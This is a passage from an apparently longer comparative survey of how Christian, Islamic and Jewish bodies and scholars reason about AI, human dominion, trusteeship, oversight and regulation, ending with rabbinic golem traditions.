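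If God holds people responsible for what their tools do, they cannot give up that responsibility, and there is no need to forbid them to try. They can, however, give up control. A commander who lets software choose the targets still answers to God for the dead, but he no longer decides who dies. The prohibition in Article 1, about dominion, therefore matters more for AI control than the one about responsibility.

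The ERLC's announcement described self-driving cars as a type of "artificial moral agent", which was a little confusing because the signatories had just denied that technology is a moral agent. Specialists use "artificial moral agent" for machines whose behaviour has moral consequences, such as a car that has to choose between two collisions.

Articles 4 to 9 apply the argument to particular areas of life. In Article 4 the signatories call medical AI an example of common grace, the kindness that God shows to believers and unbelievers alike. They deny that it will ever abolish death and, much like Leo, reject using it to improve or "complete" human beings. In Article 5 they affirm that AI will carry human biases and that people must reduce these through continual oversight. They reject using AI to bring human autonomy under the power of the state. In Article 6, on sex, they affirm marriage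 between a man and a woman and deny that sexual pleasure justifies developing or using AI, which is the closest they come to ruling out a whole class of consumer product.

In Article 7, the evangelical signatories affirm that work is part of God's plan and not a punishment, because Adam is given work in Genesis 2:15, before the Fall. They conclude that people should not use AI to move towards "lives of pure leisure", even if society becomes rich enough to pay for them. This objection would apply even if AI were shown to be safe.

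In Article 8 the signatories affirm that governments and companies should not violate privacy and personal property, "even in the pursuit of the common good". Leo teaches almost the reverse about property, saying that owners of data and algorithms must use them for the common good. The signatories also deny that a person's consent is enough to justify collecting data. In Article 9 they affirm that AI has legitimate uses in policing, intelligence and surveillance, but deny that governments may use it to suppress free expression.

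In Article 10, on war, the signatories affirm that AI may save lives and protect civilians, and they require "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI carries out or substantially enables. They deny that anyone can delegate moral culpability in war to AI. The words "or review" make this looser than Leo's rule that a particular person must make each potentially lethal decision, because an officer can review a strike after it has happened.

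In Article 11 the signatories affirm that the public should help to shape AI policy and that developers and governments should not settle the norms by themselves. They deny that anyone should give AI, "even in a highly advanced state", the governing authority that God granted to humans. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister gave an AI system named Diella the title of minister, to oversee public tenders. The signatories would have to object to the appointment even if the tenders became less corrupt. In Article 12 they affirm that AI will far surpass many human abilities and that God remains the only creator of life. They deny that AI will ever equal the worth of those who bear God's image.

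In an opinion piece excerpted in WashU's *Evangelicals take on artificial intelligence* (2019), an evangelical AI scientist welcomed the attention but found the statement disappointing. Its main defect on AI control is that it barely explains how to achieve it. The signatories name no regulator, licence or power to switch a system off, so a legislator could accept all twelve articles and still vote for a strict law, a lax one or none.

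The ERLC has since changed its view of tools. Article 2 denied only that the *use* of AI is neutral, but the ERLC's 2025 guide says that AI itself is not a neutral tool, because tools carry the values of the surrounding culture and push people towards efficiency and convenience. This view, like Leo's, places some responsibility on whoever designs the system.

### Southern Baptist resolutions since 2023

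The resolution that messengers of the Southern Baptist Convention adopted in June 2023 repeats much of the 2019 statement but explains more clearly why a more capable machine would not threaten human worth. The messengers objected that society bases its idea of the human on "human capacities" when it should rest on "divinely granted ontological status", meaning roughly the kind of thing a human is. On this view, God has settled what a human being is, and a machine's abilities cannot change that. The messengers could therefore say in the same text that AI will surpass people in some ways.

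The Southern Baptists said that companies often develop technology merely to maximise profit and efficiency, gravely harming human dignity, and asked users never to deceive others for unjust gain or "the accumulation of power". They also cited the convention's statement of faith, which tells Christians to bring industry and government under "the principles of righteousness, truth, and brotherly love". This explains why a church body would address governments. Alford (2023), in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence*, reported that the resolution would guide the convention's lobbyists as well as its church leaders.

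The national convention then turned to other subjects. The Baptist Paper's *Resolutions reflect SBC’s doctrinal commitments, cultural concerns at Dallas gathering* (2025) lists eight resolutions for 2025, on matters such as sports betting, pornography and abortion pills, and none on AI. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) summarises the eleven adopted in June 2026. The closest to AI concerns the physically gathered church in a digital age. In its text, printed in the Southern Baptist Convention's *2026 Proposed Resolutions* (2026), the messengers say that digital tools cannot replace a congregation that meets in person and that nobody should perform a baptism virtually, but they do not mention AI.

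The heads of several Southern Baptist institutions addressed AI directly that same month in Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026). The statement says that AI tools "are not moral subjects" and cannot experience salvation. It tells ministers to discuss their use of AI openly, check its output, and keep private information about church members out of it. It asks nothing of governments, perhaps only because it is addressed to pastors, so the 2023 resolution is still the main national text in which Southern Baptists ask for regulation.

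Baptists in Alabama went further in November 2026. Messengers to their state convention, which runs its own affairs, adopted a resolution on AI without changes, according to The Alabama Baptist's *Pastoral support, AI concerns among 4 resolutions* (2026). Yaffee (2026) quotes the text at length in *‘No machine bears the image of God’*. The messengers put dominion, stewardship and the image of God into a single sentence, and they say that no machine can possess or confer human dignity. They define AI as any machine-based system whose predictions, decisions or other outputs influence the real or virtual world, which is broad enough to include a spam filter.

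The messengers urge elected leaders, together with developers, to make sure that AI does not advance faster than people can "understand, test, and govern" it. None of the earlier national texts ties the pace of development to what people can govern. The messengers don't call for a pause, but if testing is already falling behind, leaders and developers can meet the request only by testing faster or building more slowly.

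### The World Council of Churches and its members

The World Council of Churches (WCC) is a fellowship of more than 350 Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, not including the Southern Baptist Convention. Its central committee adopted a statement on AI in June 2023, the same month as the Southern Baptists. The Southern Baptist messengers in New Orleans wanted leaders to develop and regulate AI with the utmost care. The WCC's summary, *WCC expresses concern over unregulated development of AI* (2023), reports that the committee was worried that AI development was accelerating without effective regulation. The committee invited member churches to press their governments for "swift action" on regulation and accountability. It also accepted that narrowly constrained uses of AI were already proving useful.

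Jerry Pillay, general secretary of the World Council of Churches, gave a fuller account in his *WCC general secretary address at the Religions for Peace 2026 International Council* (2026). He wants uniform global regulation of AI, noting that many of its pioneers think it could pose existential risks. He backs a global ban on fully autonomous weapons before anyone deploys them, and he explains what human control would require. People must be able to interrupt a system at any stage. Its operators must fully understand its capabilities and the likely consequences of using it. Identifiable people, whether programmers, commanders or governments, must answer for the harm it causes, since a machine cannot suffer punishment or reflect on what it did.

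This is much closer to a usable definition of oversight than anything in the 2019 statement. The demand for full understanding is probably too strong, because even the developers of today's large models don't fully understand them. Taken literally, it would keep such models out of weapons altogether, and Pillay might be content with that. He also says that machines can never acquire moral reasoning or empathy, which is as much a forecast about engineering as a point of doctrine. His point about punishment would support human accountability even if that forecast were wrong.

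The council's moderator, the German Lutheran bishop Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, offered ten theses on AI in June 2026. According to the World Council of Churches' *WCC central committee moderator addresses human dignity and artificial intelligence*, he said that people should neither simply condemn AI nor greet it with enthusiasm, which is almost the Southern Baptists' formula. He called responsibility "an indispensable dimension of our relationship to God", whereas the evangelicals treat it mainly as something God will examine at the judgement.

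Mainline Protestant bodies, the older and mostly more liberal denominations, have done much of their work on AI together. In August 2025 the World Communion of Reformed Churches (2025), whose members include many Presbyterian churches, organised a consultation in South Korea with the World Council of Churches (WCC), the world bodies of the Lutherans and Methodists, and an Anglican mission agency. The participants were concerned mostly with inequality. In the WCC's *Faith communities issue urgent call to transform AI from profit to life*, they ask how to convert technology that now serves "the death-dealing logic of Empire". The WCC reported that they wanted governments to protect workers displaced by automation and to secure each country's control over its own data, and companies to supply technology to poorer countries at reduced cost. Few Southern Baptists would use the language of Empire,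 but they also complained about profit in 2023.

*Support Regulations on Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was a proposal before the 2024 convention of the Episcopal Church, the main Anglican church in the United States. It is evidence of what its three sponsors wanted, which may differ from what the convention decided.

Orthodox churches take part in the WCC's work but also have their own reading of Genesis 1:26, where God speaks of both "image" and "likeness". Many Greek church fathers took the image to be what every human receives, such as reason and free will, and the likeness to be the holiness that a person may grow into. On this reading, a system that makes people's choices for them could leave the image intact and still stunt their growth towards God. In 2016 bishops from ten of the fourteen self-governing Orthodox churches met in Crete and warned, about science in general,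 that people can be fully aware of the dangers and carry on anyway.

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints published principles for its own use of AI in March 2024. Its leaders promised that AI would support and not replace people's connection with God, that people would know when they were dealing with a machine, and that staff would regularly test what the systems produce. Latter-day Saint scripture says that intelligence, meaning something eternal in each person, "was not created or made, neither indeed can be". The line seems relevant to AI, but the Church's leaders did not use it in their principles.

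### What people may build on other readings of Genesis

The Brentwood Statement says that God's image shows itself in people's "rational, relational, and representative capacities". It lists the three together, but theologians have long argued over which matters most, and the answer affects what people should worry about in AI.

In *In Our Image* (2002), Noreen Herzfeld, who has taught both theology and computer science, describes how theologians disagree about the image of God in humans. Some take it to be a property such as reason. Others, following the Old Testament scholar Gerhard von Rad, take it to be the task of ruling on God's behalf, much as an ancient king's statues represented him in provinces he could not visit. Herzfeld prefers the view of the Swiss theologian Karl Barth, who located the image in relationships between humans and God and among humans. She saw a similar division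 in AI research. Some researchers tried to reproduce reasoning, some built machines to do human jobs, and Alan Turing proposed judging a machine by its conversation.

Someone who thinks the image of God is reason will be troubled by a machine that reasons well, and may feel obliged to deny that it does. But someone who thinks the image is the task of ruling can accept such a machine as long as it doesn't govern. The 2019 statement takes this second view, which points to controls on AI in courts, government ministries and weapons. On Herzfeld's reading, the most worrying product might be a friendly chatbot with no authority over anyone. *The Artifice of Intelligence* (2023) uses Barth's description of a real encounter, in which two people look each other in the eye, speak and listen, help each other, and do it gladly. A machine without a body or feelings can't do that. Herzfeld would have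 plenty of reason to restrict a program that tells a lonely teenager it loves him, but little reason to restrict one that designs proteins.

In practice the ERLC seems to reason in much the same way. Its researchers work through twelve cases in their 2025 guide, and their verdicts depend more on relationships than on rules. They approve of AI translation for migrants who attend a church, as a stopgap until somebody can lead them in their own language. They also accept administrative help, provided nobody mistakes the software for the pastor. But they "highly discourage" a church member from using a chatbot for counselling, because she needs other believers around her, and they are alarmed by a boy who has become attached to one. None of these chatbots has taken over anyone's dominion in an obvious sense. The doctrine of dominion works well for courts and armies, but the ERLC had to draw on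 another part of Genesis for the AI its members encounter. There God says that it is not good for man to be alone.

Philip Hefner, a Lutheran theologian in Chicago, gives people much more freedom to build. In *The Human Factor* (1993) he describes humans as "created co-creators". They are created because God made them through evolution, so they depend on the rest of the living world and did not choose what they are. They are co-creators because God gave them the freedom to shape what comes next, and Hefner thinks their purpose is to bring about the future that is most wholesome for the nature that produced them. Technology is part of that purpose. Hefner doesn't rule out any kind of machine in advance, even one that acts largely on its own.

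The idea of co-creation imposes a test that covers more than human dignity. An AI system that served its users well but drained a region's rivers to cool its data centres could fail it. Pillay makes a similar complaint about AI's use of power and water. But somebody has to judge which future is wholesome, and developers tend to think well of the one they are building. The theologian Stanley Hauerwas rejected co-creation itself in a 1983 essay on Pope John Paul II's teaching about work, calling it "a remarkably bad idea" in the subtitle. He argued that God finished creating and rested, so people should not think that creation needs them to complete it. An engineer who accepts this view can still build things, but she can't believe that God's work depends on hers.

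### The same verses and different policies

Churches that share a reading of Genesis can still want different laws on war, so the reading alone does not settle policy. Pillay and the signatories of 2019 both argue from the dignity God gives to humans, and both hold that a machine cannot bear moral responsibility. Yet the signatories accept lethal action by AI under human oversight. The WCC, in contrast, joined more than 100 organisations in June 2026 in asking states and companies to halt the use of AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. According to Independent Catholic News' *WCC signs joint civil society statement on AI in warfare*, the call includes systems that only advise commanders or suggest targets.

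Other doctrines may explain some of this disagreement. The evangelicals appeal in Article 10 to just war theory, which permits some wars and limits how armies fight them. Pillay appeals to Just Peace, a newer approach that puts preventing war first. The evangelicals also say that government's main jobs are to protect people and punish wrongdoers, and people who hold that view will be wary of a global regulator. So the disagreement could be theological and still have very little to do with the doctrine of creation.

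Politics is the other obvious explanation, and comparing two bodies that differ in so many ways can't show which explanation is right. Following one body over time while its doctrine stays the same is more useful. Southern Baptists offer a good case outside AI. In their 2026 resolution on immigration, the messengers begin with the image of God, cite Genesis 1:26–27 and reject amnesty for people who broke immigration law. Religion News Service pointed out that, unlike resolutions going back to 2006, the new text does not mention a path to legal status. Neither the verses nor the convention's view of the image of God had changed. The doctrine of dominion has proved just as adaptable. Christianity Today's *Southern Baptists Criticize Oil Companies, DADT* (2010) reported that after the BP oil spill that year, messengers declared that human dominion over creation "is not unlimited" and told industry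 that it answers to higher standards than profit. That statement would fit easily into a demand for tough AI regulation.

The people who write Southern Baptist policy on AI also need support within their denomination. The ERLC survived a challenge to its conservative credentials at the 2025 annual meeting, according to the Associated Press' *Southern Baptist public policy arm survives challenge to its conservative credentials* (2025). In Alabama the messengers commended their governor, attorney general and legislature for protecting minors and vulnerable people. Yaffee's article links to a report that the attorney general had opened an investigation into OpenAI. By then, conservatives in Alabama could respectably support regulating AI companies, which may have made it easier for Baptists there to ask for more regulation. Baptists could also influence officials, since the messengers urged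 officials to take advice from Baptist pastors.

No pope or council settles such differences, so a Baptist church can ignore its state convention, and a WCC member church can decline the WCC's invitation to lobby. The Reformed churches have a stronger but rarely used option, which is to declare a *status confessionis*. This means that an issue touches the gospel itself and that Christians may not agree to differ on it. They did so over racial injustice in 1982, and suspended two white South African churches that defended apartheid. In a speech to the Reformed communion, Park (2025) asked for a confessional stance on AI and on the climate crisis. The communion began a similar process on economic injustice in 1997 and finished it with the Accra Confession in 2004. If a confession on AI begun in 2025 took as long, it would be ready in about 2032.

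## Islamic teaching: humans as trustees, and the limits on imitating God's creation

Evangelicals argue from the premise that God gave humans an authority they may not pass on. Muslim scholars start from a similar premise, because in the Qur'an God gives humans a special position on earth and will ask them how they used it. But Islamic jurists usually also presume that a new and useful thing is lawful until someone shows that it is harmful, a presumption missing from the Protestant statements. It seems to have shaped official Muslim positions on AI more than any teaching about creation.

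### One creator, and a deputy on earth

The first belief in Islam is *tawhid*, the oneness of God, which includes the belief that God alone creates. According to Qur'an 22:73, the beings whom people worship instead of God could not make a fly even if they all worked together. Humans make things, but in the Ash'ari school, one of the main schools of Sunni theology, God creates human actions too. A carpenter shapes wood that God made with an ability that God gives him, and an engineer who trains a language model is in the same position. On this view, no machine could rival God, as the Southern Baptists also said in 2023, but people could still treat a machine as a rival to God.

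Mohamed al-Gendi heads the Islamic Research Academy at Al-Azhar, the mosque and university in Cairo. In July 2026 he counted surrender to what AI tells people among the leading new questions of creed, according to the Egyptian newspaper Veto (*أمين البحوث الإسلامية*, 2026). Creed is a more serious category than law. A man who follows a chatbot's bad advice about fasting has made a mistake in practice, but if he accepts whatever it tells him about God, he has given it the authority that belongs to revelation.

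In Qur'an 2:30, God tells the angels that he is placing a *khalifa* on earth. The angels ask why he would choose someone who will spread corruption and shed blood. God teaches Adam the names of all things, and Adam recites them to the angels, who do not know them. Modern writers usually translate *khalifa* as "deputy" or "trustee" and draw from it a doctrine much like Christian stewardship. But the word can also mean "successor", and many early commentators thought it meant that humans had followed earlier inhabitants of the earth or would follow one another. Ibn Taymiyya, a Syrian jurist who died in 1328, rejected the idea that God could have a deputy, arguing that only someone who is absent needs one.

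Even on the modern reading, Muslims have to decide what qualifies a deputy. If Adam earned his rank by knowing the names, a system that knows far more names than any person is awkward to explain, as a reasoning machine is for Christians who identify God's image with reason. Qur'an 38:26 helps here. God tells David that he has made him a *khalifa* and that David must therefore judge between people truthfully. David's office consists of judging, and he will answer for his judgements.

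### The trust that the mountains refused

*Amana* means a trust, something a person holds for another and must give back or account for. In Qur'an 33:72 God offers the trust to the heavens, the earth and the mountains. They refuse it out of fear, and the human being accepts it. Most commentators understood the trust as the duty to obey God's commands, with reward for obedience and punishment for disobedience.

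Jurists call this liability to God's commands *taklif*. It begins at maturity and requires a sound mind, so a small child does not have it. An AI system does not have it either, however capable it is, because God addressed no commands to it. If a bank's software cheats a customer, the sin must belong to a person.

Other texts concern people who hold power. Qur'an 4:58 tells believers to return trusts to their owners and to judge justly. In a famous hadith (a report of the Prophet Muhammad's words or acts), the Prophet says that each person is a shepherd who will answer for the flock. In another, from al-Bukhari's ninth-century collection, he says that trust will be lost when people give authority to those who are unfit for it. So a judge could betray her trust by letting a program decide a custody case, even if the program decides well.

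This teaching resembles the evangelical rule against passing on dominion, but it is less absolute. Islamic law lets people appoint agents to buy, sell and even contract a marriage for them, provided the agent understands the task. Delegation therefore depends on whether the agent is fit. A Muslim could argue that a very reliable program is fit for some tasks. The usual reply is that fitness for authority includes being answerable to God, and making a program more reliable does not make it answerable.

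### Images, robots and artificial life

Several hadith warn people who make images of living beings. In one, God will punish them on the Day of Resurrection and tell them to give life to what they created, which they will be unable to do. In another, God asks who does greater wrong than a person who tries to create as God does, and challenges such people to create a single grain. Al-Nawawi, a thirteenth-century Syrian jurist, concluded that making images of animals or people is a grave sin because it imitates God's creation, but that pictures of trees are lawful.

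Whether the Prophet's objection to image-making rules out humanlike robots depends on the reason for it. If the offence is imitating God's creation, the robot's form matters most. A walking, talking figure with a human face is closer to what is forbidden than any statue, whereas a chatbot falls outside the wording because it has no body. If the purpose was to prevent idolatry, which many jurists also give as a reason, people's attitude to the machine matters more. A humanlike robot stacking shelves would then be fairly harmless, and a chatbot that people revere could be much worse.

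The tradition also has exceptions. Hadith collections report that the Prophet's wife Aisha had dolls, and most jurists allow them for children. This exception could cover toy robots and perhaps robots that help teach children. Muhammad Bakhit al-Muti'i, Egypt's Grand Mufti during the First World War, defended photography by arguing that a photographer creates nothing and only captures a shadow, much as a mirror does. A defender of robots could similarly argue that engineers assemble materials and do not claim to give life.

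In October 2017 Saudi Arabia, whose senior clerics have long been among the strictest on statues, announced that it had given citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a woman's face. The government evidently did not see the hadith as an obstacle. Clerics' teaching may therefore be a poor guide to a Muslim state's policy, at least on robots.

Medieval Muslims wondered whether people could make living things, a process alchemists called *takwin*, or artificial generation. Writings attributed to Jabir ibn Hayyan, many of them probably from the ninth and tenth centuries, contain directions for generating animals and even humans. The maker puts the ingredients into a mould shaped like the creature and sets the mould inside a turning sphere that imitates the motion of the heavens.

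The fourteenth-century historian Ibn Khaldun doubted that people could make a human being. He wrote that he would concede the ability to someone who knew every component, proportion and stage by which a human forms in the womb, but that nobody has such knowledge. In this argument, at least, the obstacle was the limits of human knowledge and not only a divine prohibition. The objection works less well against AI, because developers of large language models have produced abilities that they cannot explain in anything like this detail.

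### Why jurists start from permission

Jurists commonly hold that things are lawful by default, a principle they call *ibaha*. Egypt's Dar al-Ifta, the state body that issues religious rulings, applies it to AI in *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*. Its scholars quote Qur'an 45:13, where God puts everything in the heavens and on earth at humanity's service, and a hadith in which God pardons whatever he has left unmentioned. AI is therefore lawful in itself. The ruling on a particular use depends on its purpose, under the maxim that the means follow the ends. A program that finds tumours is praiseworthy and one that forges signatures is forbidden, even if their code is similar.

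The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists under the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation (OIC), which has 57 member states, took the same line in Doha in May 2025. *Fiqh* means Islamic jurisprudence. In the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the scholars declare that the "default ruling regarding the development and use" of AI is permissibility, subject to six conditions:

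1. The purpose, use, funding and outcomes of the system must be lawful.
2. It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It must protect information, and public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not threaten individuals, society or national security.
6. Its use must be honest, properly documented and transparent.

The scholars permit both the development and the use of AI, so anyone who wants a pause has to overcome a presumption that development is allowed. The conditions could still be demanding. A strict reader of the fifth condition might forbid a model that greatly increased the risk of a catastrophe, and jurists have another maxim, that preventing harm comes before gaining benefit. But the Academy's scholars did not say who should decide when a system is too dangerous.

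They also left out most of the ideas a reader might expect, including *khalifa*, *amana* and the hadith on images. None of the six conditions requires a human to supervise the system. They recommended a study of whether AI could have legal personality, which is less radical than it sounds because Islamic law has long let endowments and mosques hold property without supposing that they answer to God.

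### May a machine give a fatwa?

On religious rulings the permissive jurists turn strict, and here Muslim institutions come closest to a common position.

Dar al-Ifta's scholars conclude that relying on an AI application for a fatwa is impermissible, and they give two kinds of reason. The first is that a mufti, the scholar who issues fatwas, must be upright, perceptive and "a legally accountable Muslim", which a program cannot be however good its answers are. The second is that AI answers can be wrong or contradictory, lack a sound method, and miss changes of custom and circumstance. This objection could weaken as AI improves. If a husband shouts words of divorce in a rage, for example, the ruling may depend on his state of mind, and a good mufti will ask about it, but a chatbot could learn to ask too. In their final ruling the scholars say that "no current applications" have the flexibility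 of a qualified human, which leaves the question open for later ones. Their case would be stronger if it rested on accountability alone.

Nazir Ayyad, the current Grand Mufti, extends this caution to scripture. Ata reports in *Can Muslims use AI to interpret holy Quran?* that Ayyad considers it impermissible to rely solely on AI to interpret the Qur'an. But Ayyad writes in *Resolving Family Issues* that the Prophet did not teach Muslims to reject the tools available to them, and according to Ahram Online's *Religious guidance in the age of artificial intelligence*, he wants to integrate AI "harmoniously" into issuing fatwas.

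In September 2023, scholars of Indonesia's Nahdlatul Ulama, probably the largest Muslim organisation in the world, decided that Muslims may put religious questions to AI but may not act on the answers as guidance. ANTARA, the Indonesian state news agency, quotes Hasan Nuri Hidayatullah, who chaired the relevant commission, as saying that nobody can yet guarantee that the answers are true, even if AI's intelligence surpasses that of humans. He added that the answers were biased because non-Muslims were building the systems, and the organisation recommended that its members build their own. This second objection concerns the builders more than the technology, so it would not apply to a chatbot overseen by scholars the organisation trusted.

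In July 2026 the Indonesian Ulema Council, the country's main fatwa body, signed an agreement with Universitas Indonesia to develop such a system. "MUI GPT" will give people access to existing fatwas and information for the halal industry. Universitas Indonesia's *FMIPA UI and MUI Establish Partnership to Advance Data Science* (2026) quotes the council's secretary-general, Amirsyah Tambunan, who said Indonesians "should not be content with being merely users". The agreement also covers software that detects personality from a person's voice, which the partners say could help in selecting preachers. This fits poorly with a strong emphasis on human judgement, because choosing who may preach is also a matter of religious authority, and a voice score seems a poor guide to a preacher's character.

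Shia Islam has a further reason to require a human jurist. Ordinary believers follow a senior jurist, and the published manual of Ali al-Sistani, the leading jurist of Najaf in Iraq, requires that jurist to be alive, sane, adult and just. A believer generally cannot begin to follow a dead scholar, however complete his books. The rule predates chatbots and does not mention them, but it would exclude a program that had only absorbed the books.

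The clerics of Qom, Iran's main seminary city, have been more eager to use AI within these limits. CSIS's *Chat GPMufti* describes a partnership between the Qom seminary and local technologists, and leading clerics and technology entrepreneurs who say AI can complement jurists in issuing fatwas. Mohammad Ghotbi, who ran a technology centre in the city, told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that such tools could help a cleric issue a fatwa in five hours instead of fifty days. But a cleric who reads only the software's summary may become a mufti in name only.

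Indonesian scholars have tried to define how far AI may assist with fatwas. Akmal, in *Artificial Intelligence in Islamic Fatwa*, argues from the hadith that AI has no intention, moral awareness or legal responsibility. It may therefore search for evidence, process data and map earlier opinions, but a mufti must make the final ruling. In January 2024 Ma'ruf Amin, a cleric who was then Indonesia's vice-president, said that "AI is just a tool" and that "it cannot make a fatwa" (VOI, *Vice President*, 2024).

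### Human control in the Riyadh Charter

Muslim governments have asked for human control of AI, though the Fiqh Academy's scholars did not. The Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (ICESCO), an intergovernmental body based in Morocco, launched the Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence with the Saudi Data and AI Authority in September 2024. According to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025), all 53 member states had approved it by early March 2025.

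ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024) presents AI as a continuation of the Islamic scientific tradition. Its principles of governance include human control over AI systems, accountability for their effects, and ways for people to obtain redress and compensation. The charter also asks developers and users to have virtues such as wisdom, competence and reliability, which resemble the traditional qualifications of a mufti, and adds a principle of "truth and authenticity" for systems that produce knowledge.

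The Riyadh Charter criticizes existing international charters for ignoring local cultures, but it names seven earlier frameworks as inspiration. These include the OECD and UNESCO frameworks and the Asilomar principles, which AI researchers drew up in California in 2017. The Asilomar principles already included human control. The charter's demand for human control therefore cannot show that trusteeship leads Muslims to want oversight, because its drafters had secular models for it.

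Ahmed al-Tayeb, the Grand Imam of Al-Azhar, spoke in terms closer to trusteeship when he met the UN's deputy secretary-general in June 2026. The Muslim Council of Elders (2026), which he chairs, reports that he thought the world should worry less about how far AI will advance than about "who will regulate this advancement", by what values, and who will answer for it. He also feared that a few people could use the technology to control the fate of nations. Pope Leo had raised much the same concern a month earlier.

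### Doctrine or state policy?

Several of these bodies depend on governments that want AI widely used. Egypt's president appoints the Grand Mufti and was patron of Dar al-Ifta's 10th International Fatwa Conference, held in 2025 on training muftis for the age of AI. The Council of Elders is based in Abu Dhabi, and *The UAE Charter for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* states the government's aim to make the country a global hub for the technology.

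The link is closest in the Riyadh Charter. ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, introduces it with a fear of having too little AI, forecasting that the Islamic world will receive only 2 per cent of AI's global benefits by 2030. Leaders MENA reports that the Saudi authority's spokesperson described a new index, based on the charter, for measuring countries' readiness and progress in adopting AI, which is different from keeping it under control. ICESCO (2025) says that AlMalik presented the charter to the Fiqh Academy in Doha and also chaired the committee that drafted the decisions on AI.

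But his influence had limits. Scholars at the session wanted the Academy to include the charter in its recommendations and send it to all 57 OIC states. In the published resolution, they note only that they had reviewed it, and their two recommendations concern the study of legal personality and further symposiums. The permissive principle is also centuries older than any government's AI strategy, so jurists would probably have reached the same default about AI even if no Muslim state had spent anything on it.

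State policy explains the rule on fatwas less well. Governments keen on AI might be expected to welcome automated religious advice, and Saudi Arabia already offers some. According to an OECD description, NusukAI, an assistant in the official app for pilgrims to Mecca, gives "accurate religious guidance" in more than 180 languages and reduces reliance on human support. Guidance on the rites may not amount to a fatwa, since most of it repeats settled rules, but the distinction is less clear when a pilgrim has done something wrong and asks whether her pilgrimage still counts.

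Muftis have a personal interest in these rulings, because they are deciding whether a machine may do their job. Their readiness to build chatbots under their own supervision is consistent with both self-interest and the doctrine, which requires an accountable scholar. If an outside company produced a system that was more accurate than most muftis and had an accountable scholar checking its rulings, the fatwa bodies should accept it under the doctrine, but self-interest would give them a reason to reject it.

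A proper test of state influence would need Muslim governments that differ over AI, but nearly all the governments in question want it. Saudi Arabia and Iran have been bitter rivals, yet clerics in both countries have accepted AI as an assistant. That could reflect a shared legal tradition or a common wish not to fall behind.

Writers without an official post to protect tend to be more critical. *Artificial intelligence and being* (The Week, 2026) draws on the philosophers Seyyed Hossein Nasr and Syed Muhammad Naquib al-Attas, who see creation as a balanced order in which everything has its proper rank. It argues that AI turns things into data and so strips them of the relations that give them meaning, and that people who defer to AI put calculation above wisdom. This challenges the maxim that means follow their ends, since the damage would occur even when the purpose was good. For example,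 a student who asks a chatbot for a verse about patience may get the right verse but never meet the teachers who have passed down its meaning. The argument is less helpful to a regulator, because it also applies to search engines and perhaps to printed indexes.

Abdelnour (2026) takes a milder view in *Yapay Zekâ ve İnanç*, an article on AI and faith. He grants that AI can scan verses, hadith and legal opinions in seconds, but says it cannot experience grief, repentance or responsibility as a person does. He thinks the future of religious authority depends less on a contest between humans and machines than on combining technology with wisdom, mercy and moral accountability. Yaqub Chaudhary goes further than either in hoping that communities might opt out of AI, an idea none of the official bodies has taken up.

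## Jewish teaching on artificial beings, and traditions without a creator God

The Talmud, the collection of Jewish law and lore that scholars in Babylonia completed in about the sixth century, includes a story about a rabbi who made a man. Nobody in the story accuses him of taking God's place, whereas Muslim jurists worry about people who try to imitate God's creation.

### From Rava's man to the golem of Prague

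The story takes up a few lines of the tractate Sanhedrin (65b), translated in The Posen Library's *The Righteous Create Beings* (2025). Rava, a fourth-century rabbi, claims that the righteous could create a world if they wished, since only sin separates people from God. He creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to the man and gets no answer. Zeira concludes that a colleague made him and orders him to return to his dust. Two other rabbis study the Book of Creation, a mystical text, every Sabbath eve, and a calf comes into being, which they eat.

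Jews later called a creature like Rava's man a *golem*, from a Hebrew word for something unformed. The rabbis evidently did not think that making one was wrong in itself. Later in Sanhedrin, Abaye sorts magic into capital crimes, lesser offences and permitted acts, with the calf as his example of a permitted act. *Jewish Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence and Synthetic Biology* (Grossman, 2024) traces the later discussion. Menahem Meiri, a thirteenth-century scholar in Provence, extended the permission to natural science, including the creation of living things without sexual reproduction. Asher Weiss, a leading Orthodox authority today, is baffled by this. He cites a rabbinic saying that all the people in the world together could not give a soul to a gnat, which resembles the Qur'an's challenge about the fly. Weiss's objection is that people lack the ability, not that they wrong God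 by trying.

In about 1700 Rabbi Tzvi Ashkenazi, in *Chakham Tzvi 93*, asked whether a golem could count towards the quorum of ten people that Jews need for certain prayers. His family believed that his ancestor Elijah of Chelm had made one. The Talmud treats someone who raises an orphan as the child's parent, and the works of the righteous count as their offspring, so a rabbi's golem might be his child. But Zeira destroyed the man Rava had made, and Ashkenazi reasoned that he would not have done so if the man could have been useful in the quorum. Ashkenazi did not consider this murder, because he took Genesis 9:6 to protect only a human formed inside another human. He concluded that a golem could not count, but on legal grounds that another rabbi could dispute. According to *From Golems to AI*, some have claimed that a golem with speech and intelligence might count. Navon (2025), in *AI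 Personhood from the Perspective of Jewish Philosophy*, builds a theory of machine personhood partly on the golem texts.

Ashkenazi's son, Jacob Emden, thought the golem was an animal in human form that followed gestures as a trained dog does. He also told a story he had heard from his father, in which Elijah of Chelm saw his golem growing and feared that it would destroy the world. Elijah tore the name of God from its forehead, and the golem scratched his face as he did so, then fell back to dust.

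The idea that a maker has a duty to undo his work comes from this story and hardly at all from the Talmud, where Rava's man threatened nobody and Zeira, not Rava, got rid of him. Ashkenazi's reasoning even implies that people should keep a useful golem. The power to unmake a golem is older than the duty to do so. Sapir (2023) quotes a recipe that teaches both how to make a golem and how to destroy it. The maker walks in a circle reciting alphabets to create it, then walks backwards reciting them in reverse to destroy it.

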